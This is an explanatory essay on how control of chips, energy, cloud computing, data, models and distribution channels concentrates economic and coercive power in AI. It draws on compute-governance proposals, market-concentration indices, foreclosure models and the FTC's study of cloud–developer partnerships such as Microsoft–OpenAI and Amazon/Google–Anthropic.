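# Concentration of power through control of AI data, computing power and infrastructure

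## The layers of AI that can be controlled, and the kinds of power they give

Power over AI is concentrated when a few companies and governments control the computing power, data and infrastructure that everyone else needs to build or use it. Economists, competition authorities and security scholars study this concentration because a firm or state in that position may be able to raise prices, keep rivals out, or cut off a customer who refuses a demand. A person who types a question into ChatGPT on a phone deals with one company, OpenAI, but the answer also depends on a cloud provider, a chip designer, a chip factory in Taiwan, an electricity supplier and the owner of the phone's app store.

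This set of dependencies is usually called the AI stack. Its layers are chips, energy and data centres, cloud services, data, models, and the channels that reach users. A supplier is "upstream" of the firms that buy from it, and those firms are "downstream". Layers are the easiest way to start understanding these relationships, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a network, because a company that rents out computers, trains models and sells finished applications can be both upstream and downstream of the same firm. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations.

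### From the mine to the screen

The bottom layer consists of minerals and electricity. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing and 98% of primary production of gallium, a metal used in some chips. After the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in 2023, the Chinese government restricted exports of gallium and germanium in return. The main difficulty with electricity is the wait. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, as the economist Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, so whoever already has one holds an advantage that others cannot quickly gain with money alone.

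The next layer is chips, and different companies handle different stages of their production. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Tanner and colleagues conclude that no country controls every stage. These chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. It takes a great deal of compute before the model brings in any revenue, while running the model takes a little for each question a user asks.

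Few organisations own enough chips to do either at scale. Most rent them by the hour from cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest cloud data centres and are known as the hyperscalers.

A model also needs data: text and images to learn from, examples that people have labelled, and records to retrieve when it answers. Data access is the ability to obtain this material and use it to train, test or run a model. Publishers, hospitals, social networks and specialist contractors may all hold such data. According to Cen and colleagues' records, one contractor, Scale AI, prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete with one another.

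Once a model is trained, some developers publish its parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without permission. Others keep the parameters on servers they control and sell access through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Finally, the model has to reach people through an app store, an operating system, a search engine, an office program or a government network.

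A controller's options differ a good deal from layer to layer, and they change once the customer has started to use the thing.

| Layer | Before the customer has it | While the customer is using it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and energy | Refuse an export licence, delay a grid connection, raise the price | Stop the next shipment, cut the power |
| Chips | Refuse the sale, put the buyer at the back of the queue, raise the price | Withhold repairs and software updates; delivered chips go on working |
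| Cloud services | Refuse or ration capacity, raise the price | Monitor usage, slow the service, suspend the account |
| Data | Refuse a licence, delay it, charge more | Stop fresh data; copies already delivered remain |
| Models behind an interface | Refuse an account, admit some customers months before others | Monitor requests, alter the model, change the rules of use, withdraw it |
| Open-weight models | Hold back the next version | Almost nothing |
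| Routes to users | Reject or delay an app, charge commission | Monitor it, rank it lower, remove it |

The right-hand column separates goods from services. A company keeps little control over a chip it has sold or model parameters it has published, but one that runs the cloud account or interface can change or withdraw a customer's access within minutes. This makes operational channels important. They are the routes through which someone runs, updates, delivers or withdraws AI, such as a cloud account, a programming interface, an app store or a government network. Those who control these channels can also set the terms of service. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that these terms can determine what research a customer may do, how long the provider keeps the customer's data, and when it may suspend an account. For a customer with no alternative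 provider, these private contracts work much like regulations.

### Owner, operator and government

Several parties can control the same data centre in different ways. Suppose a ministry pays for a data centre in its own country and hires an American cloud company to run it. The ministry owns the building and the chips, the cloud company decides hour by hour whose programs run on them, and the United States has legal authority over the company wherever its machines are.

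*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the practical ability to monitor and direct systems and keep them running, across computers, networks and power supply. A government can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty, and owning the infrastructure will then be of little help if the operator's engineers stop cooperating.

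Two states can claim legal authority over the same data centre, because international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies. Both the United States and China oblige their companies to comply with official requests for data wherever it is stored. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to see how far claims over companies abroad might reach. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. These shares are rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. The paper also warns that whether a claim of jurisdiction gives a state control depends on whether the state can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

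Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" AI products, which Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes as ways to increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and the deployment of local models. How much control a buyer gains will depend on details such as who issues the software updates and who holds the administrator's password.

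### Market power and coercive power

Market power is the ability to keep prices high, terms harsh or rivals out without losing most of one's customers. Coercive power is the ability to make others do what they would otherwise refuse, by threatening them with a loss. Economists have mostly studied market power. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues for a broader definition of power, taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This includes paying too much, handing over a technology, dropping a trading partner or changing a policy.

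Market power and coercive power can exist separately, as a family moving house might find. The family hires one of the city's twenty removal firms at the going rate. The firm has no market power, because it would lose the job to a competitor if it quoted more. But once the family's belongings are locked in its van, the firm could refuse to unload them until the family deletes a bad review. This gives it coercive power until the van is empty. The only bakery in the family's new district charges a third more than bakeries elsewhere and keeps most of its customers, so it has market power. But it has no coercive power over the family, because they would shop at the supermarket across town if the baker refused to sell them bread until they deleted a bad review.

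The bakery and the van differ in how much the threatened party stands to lose, and Clayton and colleagues make this the centre of their theory. A target gives in only if giving in costs less than the punishment. Write V for what the target gets while supply continues and V′ for what it would get from its best alternative after a cut-off. The most costly demand it will accept is then

D = V − V′

A hypothetical clinic earns 100 a month using its current cloud service. If it could switch immediately to a rival service and earn 95 a month, its provider could extract a concession worth at most 5 a month. If switching would take a year, and the clinic would earn only 20 a month in the meantime, the limit for that year would be 80 a month, even though the provider's size and prices are the same. Real cloud customers are often in the second position. Marciniak observes that a customer that has fitted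 its data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider faces substantial costs in leaving. A provider may compete hard to win a customer and gain power over it afterwards.

A chokepoint is an input with one dominant supplier and no good substitute in the time available. The time limit matters because almost any input can be replaced eventually. A new chip factory often takes more than five years to build, so a buyer who needs chips this year has to rely on existing factories. Economists express ease of replacement as an elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can more easily replace one supplier's input with another's. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes the inputs most useful for threats as widely used, valuable to the target and hard to replace. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, also by Clayton, Maggiori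 and Schreger, finds that power rises disproportionately as one country nears control of the entire supply of an input, so a modest second source can remove a large part of the threat.

### The concentration index, and what it leaves out

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

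HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, considers a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Those thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which still shape American merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

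The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, doesn't measure whether those companies depend on the same supplier. If twenty companies sell transcription apps and each has 5% of the market, the index is 20 × 5² = 500. If four companies sell photo-editing services, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A regulator would worry about the photo editors because of the higher figure, even if their customers could change services in an afternoon. But if all twenty transcription apps send their recordings to the same small company's speech model, that company could shut down the whole transcription market in a morning.

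The supplier need not be large or expensive. Akimitsu's argument uses the input's share of total cost, θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the quantity used per unit of product and C is the product's unit cost. A small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would make the chip an unnoticeable 0.01% more expensive, but without gallium the chip could not be made at all. The danger with such inputs is losing the supply, and that danger cannot be judged from their price or the size of their market.

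The index is still useful for comparing layers of the stack. Akimitsu puts it at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), 1,410 for cloud services, 4,174 for high-speed memory, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, 9,804 for gallium and about 10,000 for ASML's machines. Public argument about AI monopolies has centred on models, the least concentrated layer on this list. The figures are not fully comparable, though, because the one for gallium measures concentration among countries and the others among firms. Grouping the developers of frontier models by country instead of by company raises their index from around 500 to more than 5,000. The 1,150 figure for model use also excludes people who use chatbots directly, because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models.

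The index depends just as much on what is counted. Cen and colleagues calculated it from the number of documented business relationships each company has, and got the equivalent of 540 for compute and hardware and 360 for models, far below any official threshold. They expect that weighting by revenue would give higher figures. Their network is more informative about an organisation's position than about concentration. TSMC ranks first on a score of how far upstream an organisation sits as a provider, but is not among the fifteen organisations with the most relationships, a list led by Google and Nvidia. The data are skewed towards large model developers, where the search began, and towards announced deals.

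A high concentration index does not prove market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can grow more concentrated because an efficient firm has won customers fairly. A high index is best treated as a reason to ask what buyers would do if the leading supplier refused to sell to them.

### The views in dispute

People who accept most of these facts draw different conclusions from them. Some would tolerate concentration because they think advanced AI needs enormous scale, a few sites are easier to secure than many, and competitors will arrive later. Critics of the large technology companies expect these companies to use their control of inputs to close markets to competitors, and then to gain political influence. Scholars of economic statecraft worry mainly that suppliers, or the governments with authority over them, could threaten anyone who cannot switch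 suppliers in time. The most serious concern is that advanced AI could let a few people seize power and keep it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute how quickly a customer or a country can replace the compute it loses, and whether suppliers or governments have already used access as leverage. They also dispute whether control of data and of routes to users actually shuts rivals out, and how much of this is visible in public rankings of models. The remaining disagreements are about whether concentration speeds up innovation or slows it down, and whether it gives states a reason to strike before a rival gains a lasting lead.

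## The case for accepting concentration: scale, security and later competition

People who would tolerate concentrated control of AI usually expect it to bring benefits, such as cheaper models or easier oversight, or doubt that it gives suppliers as much power as critics fear. Different people make these arguments, and some of the arguments undermine others.

### Why average cost falls with size

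*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives figures for the high cost of training a model and the low cost of running it. It cites an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A year later, OpenAI charged about $1 for every 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) that GPT-4o generated, probably close to the cost of producing them.

If F is the cost of training, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, a firm's average cost per customer is

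AC = F/q + c

The first term shrinks as the firm grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 million people subscribe to AI services, that training a competitive model costs a firm $6 billion a year, and that serving a subscriber costs $40 a year. If firms share the market equally, their costs look like this:

| Number of firms | Subscribers per firm | Training cost per subscriber | Average cost per subscriber | Total spent on training |
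|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | $20 | $60 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 100 million | $60 | $100 | $18 billion |
| 10 | 30 million | $200 | $240 | $60 billion |

Ten firms would spend $54 billion a year more on training than one firm would, and end up with ten similar models.

But lower costs do not guarantee lower prices. The single firm could charge $150, while three competing firms would charge a little over $100. Ten firms would undercut one another to win customers until the price approached $40, which is too low for any of them to recover what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of such a price war in late 2024, when many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. They compare it with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies entered and lost money for years, and the few that survived could then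 charge monopoly prices.

The same numbers show how many firms can survive. At a price p, a market of N subscribers yields N(p − c) a year to pay for training, which is enough for

n = N(p − c)/F

firms. At $100 the invented market has room for three. If the cost of training tripled and nothing else changed, it would have room for one. That is not far-fetched, since Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about threefold a year. But if the number of subscribers tripled as well, there would be room for three firms again. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They find it unclear whether these costs or the expected profits will grow faster.

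A firm can also spread the cost of training a model across many uses. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so a firm that sells to many industries recovers its costs more easily than a firm that sells to one. Economists call this an economy of scope.

Large firms also get the inputs more easily. Scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute, make a huge training run less risky for anyone who can afford one. Good public text is running short, which favours companies that own search engines, email services or video sites. Publishers have made the shortage worse. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Developers can fill part of the gap with synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, but doing so takes more compute. Researchers prefer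 employers with plenty of chips, and a newcomer often has to pay them a premium to leave.

Korinek and Vipra still worry that a lab with better internal models will build its next model faster than its rivals can, and that its lead will keep widening. They also worry about mergers and exclusive deals between model developers and their suppliers, which can cut competitors off from inputs. But such combinations also have advantages. If a chip maker and a model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, whereas a firm that makes chips and models has reason to charge less.

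The hope that competition will come later is based on how quickly newcomers have caught up so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes, and users would prefer the top model's answer to the second's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

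Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as proof that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but that condition is hard to meet. xAI had a billionaire founder and close ties to his social network, X. Like the other leading developers, it also bought its chips from Nvidia, which held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors according to one estimate from early 2024. Falling prices and capable open-weight models are good evidence of competition among models, but they do not show that a developer could find another chip supplier.

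Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the regulation of public utilities. American utility law requires electricity companies to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. A rule like that would let a few AI firms keep the savings from scale while making it harder for them to favour some customers over others. It would also need a regulator who could judge what counts as similar service when the product changes every few months.

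### Overseeing a few large sites

Korinek and Vipra want competition only up to a point, because developers in a race may cut corners on safety. They also hold that if open-weight models came to pose severe risks, releasing them would no longer be acceptable, however much it helped smaller firms. The argument from security starts from such risks. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the input to AI that authorities can most easily oversee, because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and few companies make it. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, and others at universities and research institutes.

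A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking, and they need a large building, a grid connection and permits. A regulator can therefore learn who is able to train a large model before the model exists. But satellite pictures will not show what the chips are computing, and a determined owner could put them underground or inside another industrial plant.

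Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A cloud provider could require the results of a safety audit before renting out a large cluster, and could end the rental if the customer broke the rules. Nobody can control a published algorithm this way, because anyone can copy it almost effortlessly. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

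Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, but they have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. Because compute is quantifiable, a law can apply only above a certain size. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, aimed some of its rules at training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, which was more than any university lab or start-up could afford.

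Having few suppliers makes all of this easier. TSMC and ASML each dominate a stage of production, so a government that wanted a register of AI chips would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. They also explain that oversight has to start with training because once a model exists, people can copy it and run it on relatively few chips, and no regulator could find every copy.

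Sastry and colleagues argue that concentration makes a certain kind of oversight feasible, but they do not recommend concentration. Someone who wants that oversight still has a reason to keep the number of suppliers small. This conflicts with the economic argument, because new chip designers and cloud companies would hold down prices but would also give regulators more firms to watch and smugglers more places to try.

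Sastry and colleagues see serious dangers in their own proposals. Records of who is computing what could expose private information and trade secrets. A switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely would also attract hackers. Companies might capture the regulator, and a government with authority over compute might use it to suppress dissent. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a very large training run by cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would stop anyone from acting alone, but it would give each signatory a veto over technical progress.

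Oversight through compute could also stop working. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 did, so a specialised model with dangerous abilities could fall well below any sensible threshold. Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, although the most advanced models keep needing more. Export controls encourage smuggling in the short run and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain in the long run. If China succeeds, the few suppliers on which the controls depend will no longer be the only ones.

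Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails, such as leaving consumer hardware alone and reviewing the thresholds regularly. The first is realistic because advanced AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. But such guardrails restrain regulators and do little about the power that suppliers already have over their customers. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but acknowledged that this might change.

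Physical security is a further problem, because a site that is easy for inspectors to find is also easy for an enemy to find. In March 2026 Iranian drones attacked three Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, hitting two directly. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026), an opinion article, describes this as the first military attack on commercial data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries' attention. A company with four sites can guard each one better than a company with forty, but it loses a quarter of its capacity if a drone disables one.

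### A compute lead for democracies

Some analysts care less about how many companies own the compute than about which countries it is in. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that the countries hosting the largest data centres will influence who controls advanced AI and how people use it. According to the paper, democracies have a chance of making AI safe and consistent with liberal values if they lead, while authoritarian states would gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. It adds that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which increases the risk of a catastrophic accident.

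The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this lead fragile. They built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is worse than doubling its electricity price. The same delay across the United States would move the country from first to fifth in the ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

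The ranking complicates the argument because the Emirates, which share the top of the list with the United States, are not a democracy. American companies that want to build quickly may therefore do so in the kind of state that the coalition is supposed to outpace. Hosting a data centre gives a government legal authority over it, but not necessarily operational control.

America's allies also object that they would still depend on the United States. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier models on their own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the one in Indiana that Amazon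 built for the AI developer Anthropic. They answer that even the United States cannot build enough alone, and that democracies should pool their sites, electricity, capital and industrial strengths.

Other proposals would pool resources without the United States. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to combine their compute and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. GZERO Media cites an estimate that Europe would need to spend nearly $600 billion over ten years to become self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI. Joining an American-led coalition would cost far less, but it would reduce an ally's dependence only if the ally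 received capacity that Washington could not withdraw on its own.

### What a lead in capability is worth

The Carnegie paper treats a year's delay as a serious loss. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many heads of AI companies, expects superintelligence to overcome these human and organisational limits. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

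Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want people to ask how to make those trials faster without making them less safe. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

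If this is right, a company with the best model has less power than the model's test scores suggest. Suppose a developer releases a model that finds promising drugs twice as fast as any other. Drug companies will need time to reorganise their laboratories around it, and regulators will still decide which drugs reach patients. A rival may well have a comparable model before the first of those drugs goes on sale. Customers who have not yet committed to a developer can use the delay to bargain.

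Organisations that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to change suppliers, which benefits the supplier they already use. A hospital that took three years to connect a model to its patient records and retrain its staff cannot quickly replace it. Slow adoption could also make the market more concentrated. In the earlier example with 300 million subscribers, the number of firms that could survive depended on whether the number of customers grew as fast as training costs. If organisations take decades to adopt AI and training costs keep tripling, fewer developers will survive.

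People who expect AI to automate AI research would object that the obstacles may not last. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are measuring it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. Such results date quickly, because each new generation of models may do better. They are also weak evidence about clinical trials, which would remain slow even if AI did all the research leading up to them.

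Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, unlike those who hope to keep dangerous models in a few guarded data centres. *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and warns that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

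Resilience against a supplier's power means making a cut-off less harmful. A hospital could keep a second company's model tested and ready, store an open-weight model on its own machines, and ensure that its staff can work without either. Each step reduces what a supplier could get the hospital to accept by threatening to cut it off. The steps also cost money every year, so until a supplier makes such a threat, a hospital that skips them will look better run than its neighbours.

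## The case that concentration gives firms market and political power

A supplier can profit from a customer's dependence without threatening to cut it off. It can deliver new chips late, charge the customer more than others, or watch how well the customer's products sell. Competition economists worry most about this when the customer is also a rival. This is common in AI, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to model developers and also train their own models. Critics of these companies also worry about their political power. Vipra and Myers West (2023) argued in *Computational Power and AI* that concentrated compute was expanding the political as well as the economic power of firms with access to it.

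### When squeezing a rival pays

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or offering it on worse terms. Suppose a cloud company sells compute to a developer whose chatbot competes with its own, and starts filling the developer's orders for new chips last. The developer's chatbot slows down and some subscribers leave. The cloud company loses the profit it made on the compute those subscribers used. But some of them sign up for its own chatbot, where it earns the profit on the whole subscription.

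Write u for the compute profit it loses with each departing subscriber, v for its yearly profit on a subscriber to its own chatbot, and d for the share of departing subscribers who move there. Foreclosure pays when

d × v > u

In an invented example, both chatbots cost $240 a year. For each subscriber, the developer pays the cloud company $160 for compute that costs $80 to provide, so the cloud company's profit, u, is $80. Its own chatbot needs the same $80 of compute, so its profit on each of its own subscribers, v, is $160. If 60% of the subscribers who leave the developer switch to the cloud company's chatbot, the cloud company gains an average of $96 per departure and loses $80. Driving away a million subscribers would then raise its annual profit by $16 million. If only 30% switch to it, because most prefer a third company's chatbot, it gains $48 per departure and still loses $80, so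 the same squeeze would lower its annual profit by $32 million.

The result also depends on what the cloud company can do with the idle computers, and on whether it owns part of the developer. Let r be the share of the lost compute profit that it recovers by renting the computers to someone else, s its stake in the developer, and w the developer's own profit per subscriber, which is $80 here. The condition becomes

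d × v > (1 − r) × u + s × w

| Situation | Gain per departing subscriber | Loss per departing subscriber | Does foreclosure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% move to the cloud company's chatbot | $96 | $80 | Yes |
| 30% move | $48 | $80 | No |
| 30% move, and other customers take half the idle compute | $48 | $40 | Yes |
| 60% move, and the cloud company owns 25% of the developer | $96 | $100 | No |

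When compute is scarce, a supplier loses less revenue by foreclosing a rival, because other customers are waiting for the machines. But it gains less from foreclosure when there are good alternative models, because the rival's subscribers can switch to those. Many such models exist today, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months.

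A cloud company's stake in one developer protects that developer but not its competitors. If the company owns a quarter of developer A and none of developer B, it profits when B's departing subscribers join its own chatbot and, through its shares, when they join A. A calculation of one year's profits leaves out later effects. A cloud company might pass up a profitable squeeze because other developers would notice and rent elsewhere, or accept a loss for a year or two if it expected the rival to go out of business.

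### Inside three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents for a study, which it can do even when it has no particular case against a company. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what its technology staff learned about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

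In return, the developers promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company noted in its internal documents that it was taking little risk, because if the developer ran out of money it could rent the computers to others or use them itself. The value of that alternative use is the r in the inequality, and it means the cloud company would also lose little money by refusing to supply a developer.

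The investors' rights varied by partnership. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and, until 2024, had an observer on its board. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud, and at least one had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions.

The investors also learned about their partners' businesses. At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Engineers from one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work.

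The documents show that the cloud companies had the means to disadvantage rivals, and in some cases a motive, but not that they did so. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they treated the partnerships' effect on competition as outside the scope of their study. They found that in 2023 one cloud company was unable to serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of compute but could not sign long contracts. A shortage of chips would explain this just as well as a plan to hold the start-ups back.

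Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the study but objected to its chapter on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* went further and found nothing disturbing in the study. British regulators had already closed inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships.

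### Less exclusivity, larger commitments

The partnerships have changed substantially since the FTC collected its documents. In late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's new products normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first, as before. Amazon had agreed by April 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, index.vn reported.

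Anthropic now rents compute from all three cloud companies, and its commitments to them are far larger than those in the FTC's study. It must pay Google at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion over seven to ten years, however much compute it uses, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a CNA report on the company's prospectus. The yearly commitment to Amazon has grown from under $1 billion to about $11 billion. Having three suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to impose unfavorable terms on Anthropic. But if Anthropic moved work from Amazon to Google, it would still owe Amazon the minimum, and the move would also take technical work.

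Anthropic also relies on these companies to sell its products. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. The two kept about 16 cents of every dollar. They can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that this could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models. Their shares in Anthropic carry no votes, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, so their influence comes from supplying its compute and selling its models.

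### Rivals that the partnerships paid for

Defenders of the partnerships reply that OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist without them. The FTC found that the cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and compute for both developers. They also provided discounts, some much larger than advertised, and engineers to fix technical problems. Ferguson thought AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology firms since they became dominant. He wanted the FTC to avoid stifling the new industry while making sure that the incumbents did not control the companies that might overtake them.

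Later events support part of this reply. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI grew strong enough to negotiate an end to exclusivity. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents selling through the large cloud providers as an advantage, because they give it access to customers it would struggle to reach alone.

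But the developers might have raised the money without giving investors exclusivity or a view of their sales. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 led by GIC and Coatue, two investment firms that do not run large clouds. Anthropic was a proven business by then, so the round is weak evidence of what terms it could have refused in 2023. The reply also doesn't address the position of a developer without a partnership, whose cloud supplier now owns part of its competitor.

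### Money that returns to the investor

In circular investment, a supplier buys shares in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the company's compute. The compute costs the company $2.4 billion to provide. The company has in effect paid $2.4 billion for shares that would cost any other investor $4 billion, so it can outbid a pension fund for the same stake. It loses this advantage if the developer would have bought the compute anyway, because it has then paid the full $4 billion for its shares.

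Chip companies make similar deals. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that the companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) describes a growing network of such arrangements, including OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, argues that cloud companies are best placed to gain in the long run, because developers need more and more cloud computing whether or not any single AI product succeeds.

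The same arrangements can multiply losses. If a developer's sales fell short, its supplier would lose orders just as the supplier's shares in the developer lost value. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that America will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, according to an essay by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect. That would be 3.63% of national income a year, compared with 2.24% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890. To justify the spending, yearly AI revenue would have to reach $3.5 trillion by 2032. Fortune (2026) notes that until recently investors were reassured because the large technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of profits. But four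 of them have issued more than $200 billion of bonds this year, by Zuckerman's count.

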